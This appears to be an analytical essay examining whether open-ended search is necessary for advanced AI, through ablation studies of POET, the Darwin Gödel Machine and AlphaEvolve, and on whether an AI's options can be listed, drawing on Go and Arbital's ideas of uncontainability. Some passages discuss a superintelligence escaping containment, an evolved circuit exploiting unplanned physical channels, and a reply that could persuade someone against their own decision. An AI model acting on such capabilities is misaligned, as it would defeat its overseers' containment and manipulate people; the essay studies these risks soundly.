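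Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found much weaker performance in *TASTE*, which asks models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A score of 60% means about 55 correct choices, and someone guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. With so few pairs, the original result is only weak evidence that the best model had any judgement of this kind, and the rerun is not good evidence that newer models have less.

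Existing records may not teach a model to choose good problems, since people seldom write down why they pursued one idea and dropped another. But developers could collect more of this information, for example by recording how a large number of research projects turned out. The lack of good records therefore suggests that this training would be difficult, but it doesn't show that only an open-ended process could teach a model to choose its own problems.

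## Do experiments show that open-ended search is needed?

Experiments show that open-ended search can help, sometimes by a wide margin, but not that it is necessary. The most informative ones are *ablations*, in which researchers remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it does. Here they remove a reward for novelty, a growing set of problems, an archive of candidates that aren't currently the best, or another part that keeps the search from heading straight for a goal.

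### Novelty search in mazes

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested novelty search on simulated robots in a maze. An evolutionary algorithm designed the neural networks that steered the robots. In the goal-directed version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal, measured in a straight line. In the novelty version, it scored higher the further it finished from where other robots had finished. For a robot that stopped at $x$, the novelty score was

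$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_1,\ldots,\mu_k$ are the nearest finishing points of other robots, including some from earlier generations. The goal appears nowhere in this formula. A third version selected robots at random, and the settings were otherwise the same in all three.

The mazes had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot had to move away from the goal before it could reach it. In the harder maze, novelty search produced a successful robot in 39 of 40 runs. Goal-directed search succeeded in three runs, no better than random selection, which succeeded in four. In the easier maze, novelty search and goal-directed search both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about 18,000 attempts on average, compared with about 56,000 for goal-directed search.

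Novelty search had a smaller advantage with the two-legged robots. Over 50 runs of each method, robots from novelty search walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those from goal-directed search. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best from goal-directed search.

Novelty search succeeded in the harder maze partly because the walls limited the new places a robot could reach, so that result alone doesn't show that some problems require a search without a goal. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only five of 100 runs and goal-directed search in two, which isn't a significant difference. Without those walls, a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze.

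The goal-directed search also used a poor score. If the score had measured distance along the corridors instead of through the walls, dead ends would no longer have scored well, and goal-directed search would probably have done much better. Lehman and Stanley could reply that nobody knows the route to the solution of an ambitious problem. That is reasonable, but it repeats the stepping-stone argument, which is an assumption of the maze experiment and not something it tests. They themselves warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than searching for a goal.

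### POET and its obstacle courses

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that builds its own obstacle courses, whereas novelty search explores a maze that somebody else has built. POET starts with a flat course and an untrained two-legged robot. Every so often, it makes altered copies of the courses that its robots can already cross, for example with wider gaps or taller stumps. It keeps a copy only if the course is neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots, and it gives priority to courses unlike those it has already made. Once it has 20 courses, it retires the oldest to make room.

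Meanwhile, each robot trains on its own course. POET also regularly tests the robots on each other's courses, and if a robot from another course does better than the current one, a copy of it takes over that course. About half of the roughly 19,000 attempts in each run led to a replacement.

One of these transfers began with a robot that had learned to shuffle across flat ground on its knees, which was good enough there. POET copied it to a course with small stumps, where the copy eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the standing robot back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349. The kneeling robot, given the same amount of training, reached 309 and never stood up.

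Wang and colleagues compared POET with three simpler methods. In the simplest, they trained new robots directly on five difficult courses that POET had created and solved. They used the same learning method as POET and made five attempts at each course. A robot needed 230 points to succeed, and the best scores on the five courses ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. The robots lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to walk up to an obstacle and stop, and never tried anything that might have got them across.

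As a better control, Wang and colleagues trained each robot on a series of courses that started flat and gradually became more like the target course. They tried this on 18 target courses, again with five attempts each. It often worked for courses in the easiest of three groups but failed on the two harder groups. They also ran POET three times with the transfers turned off, and it solved no courses in the hardest group.

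Wang and colleagues conclude that the open-ended process produced skills that a direct curriculum could not. This fairly describes what happened, but there are two problems with treating it as evidence that open-ended search is necessary.

The first is how they chose the courses and the budget. All the target courses were ones that POET had already solved, and POET can't be directed at a course picked in advance. The gradual control received as many training steps as POET had used on the line of courses leading to the target. That count left out the rest of POET's run, although the whole run trained robots on up to 20 courses at once for as many as 25,200 rounds, or up to about 500,000 training steps. The comparison is fair to someone who wants all the robots that POET produced, but someone who wants a robot for one particular course could have used all of those steps on that course.

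The second problem is that POET differs from the gradual control in several ways: it has many courses, it moves robots between them, and it has no target. The run without transfers shows that moving robots between courses matters a great deal, but a goal-directed method could do that too. It could create 20 easier variants of the target course, train a robot on each, and swap the robots whenever that helped. None of the three controls does this, so the experiment doesn't show whether having no target contributed to POET's success.

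### A coding agent that rewrites itself

A *Gödel machine* is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. Its system, the DGM, is a collection of coding agents, each made up of a foundation model and ordinary code that gives the model tools and organizes its work. The DGM changes this code but not the model.

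It begins with one simple agent in its archive. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive. A separate model reads the record of a task the agent failed and suggests an improvement, which the agent then makes to a copy of its own code. The copy takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The system chooses parents at random, but with unequal chances. An agent that has solved a fraction $\alpha$ of its tasks and already has $n$ working offspring gets the weight

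$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, while one that solves 20% and has no offspring has a weight of about 0.05. The better agent is therefore about ten times as likely to become a parent at first. Once it has nine offspring and the weaker agent still has none, the two are about equally likely to be chosen, which is why the DGM keeps returning to agents that look mediocre.

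Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench, agents resolve real issues in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming tasks in several languages. They also ran versions that each lacked one part of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always changes the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
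| Archive, but always changes the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-modification: the starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Without the archive, the DGM made almost no progress, but that version always built on its latest agent, even when the latest change had made the agent worse. A fairer control always built on the best agent so far, and it achieved about two thirds of the full system's improvement on both benchmarks. The remaining third is a better estimate of what the DGM gained by building on agents that weren't the best.

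The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent provides some direct evidence of how this helped. Twice, a change lowered the score, and the DGM built on the worse agent anyway. The version that always changes the best agent would not have built on either of those agents. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, takes this idea further. It guides its search by the performance of whole family lines of agents, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

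Chance could account for some of the remaining third. On Polyglot, the full system solved 19 tasks and the version that always picks the best agent solved 15, or 30%. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on this benchmark and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so 30% would be an unusually bad run. They report no such repeats for the controls or for SWE-bench. The full system also cost more, at about $22,000 for one run on SWE-bench, compared with about $10,000 for the version without an archive or the one without self-modification. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stagnates. That may well be true, but nobody knows how the cheaper versions would have performed with another $12,000.

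On Polyglot, switching models was also a much easier way to get the same improvement. With o3-mini, the starting agent scored 14.2% on the full benchmark, and the DGM raised this to 30.7%. When Zhang and colleagues ran the starting agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, it scored 32.0% without any self-modification. The agent that the DGM had evolved scored only slightly higher with that model, at 33.3%. The changes the DGM made on SWE-bench carried over to a different model far better. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. But people had also built an open-source agent by hand that did about as well on SWE-bench as the DGM's best, and some commercial agents did better.

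In the DGM, people wrote the procedure that turns a failed task into a suggested improvement, and the system couldn't change it. Its successor, described in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), can rewrite that procedure as part of its own code. The new system did about as well as the DGM on Polyglot, and it also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. What it learned about improving agents in those two areas then helped it produce better agents for grading mathematics.

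*Hyperagents* also reports control experiments in which versions of the system without the archive or without self-improvement made little or no progress. It describes this as "highlighting the necessity of each component", but claims only that this particular system does badly without either one. It also notes that the tasks, scoring and foundation models were fixed, as was the method of choosing parents in the main experiments, and that the results don't yet establish unlimited improvement.

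### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, uses a foundation model to evolve entire programs. An automatic evaluator scores them, and a database keeps programs of different kinds as well as the highest-scoring ones. According to *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous method, which dated from the 1960s.

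The paper's most relevant ablation gives the model the same starting program every time, so it can't build on earlier results. DeepMind tried this on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem (how many equal spheres can touch a central one). The full system did better on both problems with the same computing power, averaged over three runs. The paper reports these results as curves rather than final scores. The system also did worse when it used only a small model or when the model received no background on the problem.

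A later comparison was less favorable to this kind of search. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two very simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used models from the same family. The simpler of the two asked a model for many separate programs and kept the best one, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other showed the model a random selection of its earlier programs, without favoring the good ones, and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

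These results are compatible with DeepMind's ablation. ShinkaEvolve still beat the simplest method on five problems, and evolution may need a budget of more than $20 to show its advantage. AlphaEvolve, which probably had a much larger budget, found 593 spheres for the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, while the simple methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost. But their results show that a complicated evolutionary system can seem essential when nobody has tried a simple method.

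*CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open-source system, gives an example in which evolution sped up the search but wasn't necessary. The problem was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. A naive baseline matched the full system's result but needed more than twice as many attempts. With 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. But if the 26-circle experiment had stopped halfway, evolution would have seemed necessary there too.

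### What the search cannot change

Gideoni and colleagues found that how people set up a problem mattered more than the search method. One of the nine problems is to lower a bound in Fourier analysis. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all lowered it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as the first.

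They conclude that current systems have "a confined form of open-endedness", because the systems don't alter the parts of the problem that matter most. The existing experiments therefore haven't tested the kind of open-endedness that the argument is about. A supporter of open-endedness could still argue that if the large gains come from changing the problem, a system that could do this for itself might go much further, which would be a good reason to build one.

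People currently do much of this work. AlphaEvolve's user typically supplies the evaluator, which determines what counts as progress (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using the system, adds that users also supply a description of the problem and a starting program. The search was automatic, but experts spent months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it toward valid solutions, and they had to keep correcting what it was searching for.

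The same is true of the other systems. Wang and colleagues chose the types of obstacle that POET could use and set a maximum for each. The DGM can't score more than 100% on its benchmark. Like AdA, which levelled off after about a month, these systems are open-ended for a while at most. Experiments with them can test whether it helps to keep a varied collection of stepping stones, but not whether a system has to keep producing new things forever.

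Some searches stop improving long before they reach any such limit. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a system that evolved programs for predicting the properties of molecules. When it relied on its foundation model's existing knowledge, its best score rose from 0.791 to 0.797 in the first generation and then stopped improving. When it could also look up published research, its best score reached 0.815 by the fifth generation, so in this case access to research helped more than evolving for longer.

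### Why an ablation cannot establish necessity

Let $S(m,b)$ be the best score that a method $m$ reaches with a budget $b$. An ablation compares one method $m$ with a version $m'$ that lacks open-ended search, and finds that

$$S(m,b)>S(m',b)$$

on some task. The training claim is far more general. For a task that amounts to building superhuman AI, it says that $S(m',b)$ stays below the required level for *every* method $m'$ without open-ended search, and for every budget $b$. If "every budget" becomes "every budget that anyone could afford", the claim is weaker but would matter just as much in practice.

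An ablation tests only one such method, and usually a bad one, because the rest of the system was designed to work with the missing part. A tricycle falls over if somebody removes a wheel, but that doesn't show that a vehicle needs three wheels. A bicycle works well with two because it was designed for two. Likewise, the DGM without its archive is not the best goal-directed coding agent that anyone could build.

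How good a search method looks can depend on which methods it is compared with. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) mainly used evolution guided by a language model to search for quantum error-correcting codes. On one measure, how much quantum information the codes could store, the guided search scored 704 and random search scored 299. An ordinary genetic algorithm, which makes its changes without a language model, scored 1,037 with 14,000 evaluations, compared with 213,000 for the guided search. This measure ignored how well the codes resist errors. When the researchers took that into account, the guided search's best code was about three times as good as those from another ordinary genetic algorithm. Neither kind of evolutionary search was open-ended in the full sense, but even if an open-ended search beats a weak method, that is little evidence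 that it would beat a stronger one that nobody has tried.

Noise makes the problem worse when the differences are small. Gideoni and colleagues also tested methods that design agents automatically, using problems from a mathematics competition. When each design was evaluated only three times, the searches tended to select designs that had scored well by luck. After ten evaluations, there was no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve and the simplest baseline. Every automatic method did worse than a handmade agent that answered each question several times and took the most common answer. The DGM also uses noisy tests to search for agent designs, though it gives its most promising agents longer tests.

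### A better experiment

Researchers could come closer to testing whether open-ended search is necessary by choosing goals at several levels of difficulty before the search begins. They would give the goal-directed systems the same foundation model, human data and total computing power as the open-ended system, and put as much effort into designing them. At least one goal-directed system should keep an archive and move solutions between easier versions of the task, so that the main remaining difference is whether the search has a target.

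The researchers would then increase the budget until each method succeeded or clearly stopped improving, and repeat every run several times. For each level of difficulty $d$, they could calculate

$$r(d)=\frac{\text{cost of success for the best goal-directed method}}{\text{cost of success for the open-ended method}}.$$

If $r(d)$ stayed near 2 however hard the goals became, open-ended search would be faster but not necessary. If it rose from 2 to 20 to 200 as the goals became harder, goal-directed search would soon need more computation than anyone could supply, and open-ended search would be necessary in practice. POET's results are some evidence for the second pattern, because the gradual control did reasonably well on the easiest courses and fell further behind on the harder ones. But Wang and colleagues tested only one amount of training for each course, so we can't tell whether the control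 needed ten times as much training or could never have succeeded.

The open-ended system should also be able to change how it represents a problem. For example, researchers could give it the original version of the Fourier problem and see whether it finds the better version by itself. Most of the DGM's advantage on Polyglot disappeared when the model changed, so researchers should also repeat the experiment with stronger foundation models to see how often that happens.

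Even this experiment could not prove that open-ended search is necessary, because some goal-directed methods would always remain untried. A single success by a goal-directed method would be enough to disprove necessity for that task. If many well-designed rivals failed on many kinds of task, and fell further behind as the tasks became harder, it would be reasonable to start believing the training claim. Applying that result from robots and coding benchmarks to superhuman AI would still be a large extrapolation.

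## In what senses can a system's options be listed?

A short rule can usually generate every option a system has, and people can often list the outcomes the system might bring about. Listing the options so that someone could read through them all is much harder, and adding what each option would do is harder still. The rules of Go determine every move a player can make, yet Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for expert players. A system can therefore be open-ended even when all its options can be worked out from known rules.

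### A rule that generates every option

The web page *The game of Go*, by computer scientist John Tromp, sets out the whole game in ten short rules he wrote with Bill Taylor. Players take turns placing a stone on a 19×19 grid or passing. A group of stones comes off the board if it has no empty point next to it. Nobody may recreate an earlier position, and two passes in a row end the game. A computer can use these rules to generate every legal move in any position. Every game must end because there are finitely many positions and none may recur, so with enough time the computer could also generate every possible game.

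*The Number of Legal Go Positions* (Tromp, 2016) gives the exact count for the 361-point board. Each point is empty, black or white, which gives $3^{361}$ arrangements, but a position is legal only if every group of stones touches an empty point. About 1.2% of the arrangements are legal, which is approximately $2.08\times 10^{170}$ positions.

Tromp counted the positions without listing them. His program moved across the board one point at a time, keeping track only of the colors of the last 19 points, which of those stones still needed an empty neighbor, and how they were connected. Two partly filled boards that match in these respects can be completed in the same ways, so the program could count them together. The calculation still took more than 250,000 processor-hours. If each processor had spent that time listing a billion positions per second, together they would have listed fewer than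 $10^{18}$.

We can have the rule without knowing how long the list is. Chess has far fewer legal positions than Go, but *Using Go in Teaching Theory of Computation* (Farr, 2019) describes the exact number for chess as unknown and practically unknowable. Vice's *After 2500 Years a Chinese Gaming Mystery Is Solved* reports that Tromp hoped only to show that the number lies between $10^{44}$ and $10^{45}$.

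A language model has a listing rule too. Suppose a model writes with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every reply is 1,000 tokens long. The number of possible replies is

$$100{,}000^{1000}=10^{5000}.$$

A few lines of code could generate every possible reply of up to 1,000 tokens, given enough time. The list would be finite but useless, because it would contain a correct proof of every theorem that has a short enough one, mixed in with a vast number of wrong proofs. An explanation of entropy fits into 1,000 tokens, so it would have been on the list before any physicist had the idea. The list depends only on the vocabulary and the maximum length of a reply, so it is the same for a superhuman AI as for a program that picks tokens at random. It sets an outer limit on what a system can write but doesn't show how capable the system is.

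### An encoding for every environment

Clune's work on AI-generating algorithms contains a far more general listing rule. POET could vary only the hills, gaps and stumps on its obstacle courses, so it could not produce a door, a swimming world or a game of chess. Clune wanted an encoding (a way of describing environments) that could express any possible learning environment. He called this "Darwin Complete", by analogy with "Turing complete", which describes a system that can carry out any computation. His group's candidate was a neural network that generates environments, with each setting of its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) specifying an environment.

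Someone could therefore list the environments by going through the settings in order. A network with a million weights, each stored in 16 bits, has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ settings, or about $10^{4{,}800{,}000}$. No network of a fixed size and precision can express every environment, so a complete list would have to include ever larger networks and would never end. Any environment that a computer can run would still appear on it after a finite number of steps.

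Everything an algorithm could produce with this encoding is already on the list, even if its results surprise people for centuries. If the encoding can already express everything, there is no larger space to move to, so the distinction between searching a space and enlarging it, which is so important to open-endedness researchers, makes no difference to this kind of list. A new concept changes only how easily a search can find things.

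Clune recognized that a search may not find every environment a network can express. He warned that his group's networks might be so expressive that the search would become intractable. One remedy he suggested was to confine all the environments to a simulator based on our laws of physics, which would shorten the list and make what the system learned more likely to be useful in our world.

### A list someone could read

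At any one turn, a Go player has at most 362 options, since there are 361 points and the player may also pass. Anyone could read that list in a few minutes. But a course of action usually takes many steps, and the list grows very quickly with each one. If nobody passes or captures a stone, the first ten moves can go in

$$361\times 360\times\cdots\times 352\approx 3\times 10^{25}$$

ways. Reading one of these per second would take about $10^{18}$ years.

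The same thing happens with the language model. At one token per second, someone could read every possible first token in about 28 hours, but reading every possible pair of tokens would take more than 300 years.

Whether a readable list exists therefore depends on how much counts as one option. A list of single steps is short but uninformative. Someone who knows that a model's next token might be "the" still can't tell whether the model is writing a recipe or a computer virus. A list of whole replies would contain that information but would be much too long to read.

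### What each option would do

For a single turn at Go, the most useful list would have 362 moves, each marked as winning or losing if both sides then play perfectly. Only the oracle that Hughes and colleagues imagine, which knows the best strategy, could mark them. When Tromp told other Go programmers about his result in *Number of Go positions computed at last* (2016), one asked whether it gave any clue to how hard the game is to solve.

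The number of positions doesn't settle that question. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three coins from a pile of $2\times10^{170}$ coins, and whoever takes the last coin wins. This game has about as many positions as Go, but players can assess every move with one rule: a move wins if it leaves a multiple of four coins. Go is hard because nobody has found a similar shortcut, and there may not be one.

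AlphaGo's most famous move, Move 37, shows that a list of options can leave out how good each one is. AlphaGo played it in 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. According to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Any beginner could have listed Move 37 among the legal moves by writing down all of the roughly 325 empty points, but that list would not have shown how good the move was, which even the experts misjudged.

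Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Someone choosing an empty spot at random would have picked it about once in 325 tries. In this case, knowing how good players usually play made the right move about thirty times harder to guess.

Hassabis thinks true invention would require an AI to create a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just a new strategy for playing it. The rules of Go take up fewer than 1,000 tokens, so the list of $10^{5000}$ replies already contains the rules of many such games. But the list doesn't distinguish them from the rules of bad games.

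Outside games, it is harder to describe what each option would do, because an option's effect also depends on the circumstances. The same reply might persuade one reader to sell a house and have no effect on another. If the reply is a computer program, there are also mathematical limits on what anyone can work out about its behavior in advance.

### Outcomes without the means

A game of Go has only three outcomes: Black wins, White wins, or they tie. This list is complete and easy to read, and people can often predict the outcome without knowing how it will come about.

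Arbital, a website where the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about advanced AI, uses Deep Blue as an example in its article *Vingean uncertainty*. Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. If its programmers could have predicted each of its moves, they could have played those moves themselves and been as good as it was. To build a program that played better than they did, they had to give up being able to predict its moves. But they knew that it would try to win, and the better it became, the more confident they could be that it would succeed. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* describes this combination as becoming more certain of the final outcome while becoming less certain of the next move. Both articles are named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who found that he couldn't write a convincing story about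 a character much more intelligent than himself.

An Arbital thought experiment shows that a list of possible moves, even with a probability for each, isn't enough to predict who will win. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and someone who can't judge them gives each a 5% chance. Now replace Deep Blue with RandomBlue, a program that picks its moves at random using those same probabilities. The moves and probabilities are the same for both programs, yet anyone would expect Deep Blue to beat a decent player and RandomBlue to lose to one.

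A surprising move by Deep Blue should worry its opponent because the move is probably strong, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

This could not happen to someone who was logically omniscient, meaning able to work out all the consequences of their beliefs. Such a person would know exactly which move a perfect player would make. Standard decision theory assumes logical omniscience, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this makes the theory ill suited to studying how an agent can trust another agent, or its own future self, without predicting its actions.

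Real people aren't logically omniscient, so they have to reason about an agent's goals and how well it can achieve them. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody could precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence would do, even knowing its goals. But he also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that some outcomes would remain predictable, such as a superintelligence spreading through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom may be wrong, but his prediction, like "Deep Blue will win", gives a result without specifying how it would be achieved.

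These predictions work best when people know the agent's goal, as they did with AlphaGo. The kind of search Clune describes has no final target. Arbital suggests that some inferences are possible even then. Someone who found a well-designed alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that the cables were meant to carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. That guess is reasonable, but it is a much weaker prediction than who will win a chess game.

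It is also harder to be sure that a list of outcomes is complete when no rule book defines them. Adding "anything else" as a last entry makes any list complete, but that entry then covers every outcome nobody thought of.

### Listing and predicting

People can list outcomes they can't predict. After 200 flips in the coin-flip walk, for example, the counter must be at an even number from −200 to 200. Anyone can list these 201 positions before the first flip and calculate the exact probability of each, but the best single guess, zero, is right less than 6% of the time.

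The 2024 definition depends only on prediction, so the walk still counts as open-ended for an observer who already had a list of every position.

People can also predict an outcome without being able to list the ways to reach it. In Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a friend who lives in an unfamiliar city drives a visitor to the airport. The visitor can't guess the next turn, and couldn't list the possible routes without a map, but is confident of arriving at the airport because the friend knows the city and wants to get there.

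A complete list of a superhuman AI's options would not make the AI predictable, so an argument that people can't predict it does not by itself show that they can't list its options.

### Narrow and rich domains

Where a system acts largely determines how many kinds of list are available. In a simple game such as noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), two players could fill the nine squares in $9\times8\times\cdots\times1=362{,}880$ orders, and many games end before the board is full. A computer can search them all almost instantly and record the result of each, and a person reading one per second would finish in just over four days. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, so superhuman intelligence gives no advantage against such a person.

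*Rich domain*, another explanation from the Arbital project, calls a domain *rich*, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that it has two features. First, its possible strategies are too numerous and have too little pattern for people to search for all the best ones. Second, people don't know enough about how the domain works to rule out particular events with certainty. A narrow domain lacks these features. Go on an abstract board has the first feature, since nobody can find all the best strategies, but hardly any of the second, since people can be certain that no legal move will put a stone outside the grid.

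A real game of Go, however, takes place in the physical world, where players can do more than make legal moves. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess that are not chess moves, such as annoying the opponent, bribing the referees, or switching the pieces while nobody is looking. *Rich domain* ranks real-world noughts and crosses as richer than abstract Go, even though a child can master noughts and crosses and nobody has solved Go.

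If a language model can affect the world only through replies of 1,000 tokens, then the $10^{5000}$ replies are all its options, however clever it is. But a rule for listing a system's options is complete only if its author knows every channel through which the system can affect the world, and developers may overlook some. *Rich domain* mentions an evolutionary algorithm that had to make a clock circuit out of transistors and did it by turning them into a radio. The algorithm was not intelligent in any ordinary sense, but it tried arrangements that engineers would not have considered, and some of them used physical effects that nobody had planned for.

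People may also lack the knowledge to recognize what an option does. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone from the 11th century who wants to cool a house. This person might think of running river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't recognize the sketch as a way to cool the house, because they wouldn't know the facts about pressure, temperature and electricity that make the machine work. Yudkowsky calls an agent *strongly* uncontainable if it knows facts that other people don't and can use them to succeed in ways those people wouldn't recognize even if they saw the plan in advance.

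A full description of an air conditioner would fit into 1,000 tokens, so an 11th-century homeowner could have a complete list of replies of that length and still not know which one would cool the house. In Go, the experts who misjudged Move 37 knew all the rules, and with unlimited computing power they could have calculated what the move would do. But finding out that an air conditioner works would have required experiments, because 11th-century physics didn't contain enough information to calculate it.

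It is debatable how many such surprises remain. As a working rule, Arbital proposes assuming at least a one-in-three chance that any superintelligence is uncontainable, unless its options are about as limited as those of a machine that only determines whether mathematical statements have proofs. The page doesn't derive this figure, so it is better treated as advice to be cautious than as an estimate. *Strong uncontainability* argues for caution on historical grounds, since people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the methods of the 20th, and there is no obvious reason to think that our generation is the first to know all the real laws of nature.

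But in well-understood domains, people can cross some outcomes off the list without knowing anything about the agent's methods. The same page argues that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals, because people know the rules of chemistry precisely and understand where they come from. It also treats the absence of visible aliens as weak evidence against faster-than-light travel, since such travel would make that absence harder to explain. Arguments like these help least with human psychology, which the page gives as an example of a complicated domain full of unknown pathways. No known law of physics rules out a 1,000-token reply that would persuade a careful person to do something they had firmly decided not to do.

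## Does open-endedness make a complete list impossible?

Open-endedness rules out a complete finite list only for a system that runs forever and involves no chance, and even then a short rule may generate everything the system will ever produce. A system that runs for a limited time and produces things of limited size always has a finite list, though it may be far too long to read. Most of the well-known arguments from computability theory, philosophy and biology that seem to prove much more show only that nobody can write down beforehand what each option would do.

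### From novelty to an infinite list

The 2024 definition leads to an infinite list if we make two assumptions. One is that the system is deterministic. The other is that at any time $t$ the observer makes a single guess, $\hat X_t$, about everything that comes later. The loss for a later artifact then depends only on what that artifact is:

$$\ell(t,T)=L(\hat X_t, X_T).$$

Pick any later artifact. Novelty requires one further on with a higher loss, then another with a higher loss still, and so on without end:

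$$L(\hat X_t,X_{T_1})<L(\hat X_t,X_{T_2})<L(\hat X_t,X_{T_3})<\cdots$$

Two identical artifacts would have the same loss, so all the artifacts in this chain are different. The system therefore produces infinitely many different things, and no finite list contains them all. A list of the system's options has to include at least everything the system will actually do, so that list is infinite too. (The losses must keep rising, but they needn't grow without limit. The series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on would do.)

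There are only finitely many texts of any given length, so a system like this that writes text must eventually exceed any length limit. Under these assumptions, a deterministic model whose replies never exceed 1,000 tokens can't satisfy the definition forever. A system that does satisfy it will eventually produce an artifact too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, so a human can't remain its observer forever.

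### A lamp with two states

Neither assumption is a formality. Suppose a lamp has a 10% chance of switching on or off each minute. The observer guesses that it will stay as it is, and the loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]=\frac{1-0.8^{\,T-t}}{2}.$$

A guess about the lamp's state one minute ahead is wrong 10% of the time, and a guess about ten minutes ahead is wrong about 45% of the time. The error rate keeps rising toward 50% without reaching it, so a later minute is always harder to predict, and watching for longer always helps. The lamp is therefore infinitely open-ended by the 2024 definition, even though the complete list of its artifacts is "on" and "off".

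This is the coin-flip walk again, with the number of positions cut to two. The lamp shows that a system can meet the definition and still have a list short enough to memorize. (Subtracting the error due to chance, one of the repairs that Hughes and colleagues suggest, would exclude both.)

Without the other assumption, even a machine that prints the letter A forever can count as open-ended. Suppose an observer expects A every time but is less confident further ahead, giving A a 90% chance of coming next, an 81% chance of coming after that, and so on. If the loss is the probability the observer gave to other letters, it is higher for letters further ahead and falls as they get closer. The machine then meets the definition with a single artifact, because the definition doesn't require the observer to be sensible.

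### What a rule can still do

A counter that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on is deterministic, yet it is open-ended for an observer who always guesses the last number seen and measures error as the distance between the guess and the actual number. No finite list can contain all of the counter's output, but the rule "start at 1 and keep adding 1" generates all of it.

The same is true of any deterministic program that receives no outside input, because the program is itself a rule for generating its artifacts. Anyone with a copy can run it and record the output. But if the program needs a thousand years to reach a certain proof, a copy on the same hardware will need a thousand years too, so it gives no advance warning of the proof unless it runs on a faster computer.

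If a system is only finitely open-ended, like AdA with its horizon of about a month, the list doesn't have to be infinite. The system produces at most one artifact per time step, so if it is deterministic, it produces no more artifacts than there are steps before the horizon. If chance is involved, the list must include everything the system might have produced. That list is much longer, but it is still finite if the artifacts are of limited size.

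### Machines that repeat themselves

Every real computer has finite memory, which limits what it can do alone. A machine with $n$ bits of memory has $2^n$ possible states. If it is deterministic and closed, meaning that nothing enters from outside, each state leads to exactly one next state. Within $2^n$ steps it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats the same loop. A machine with three bits has eight states, so it must revisit one within eight steps.

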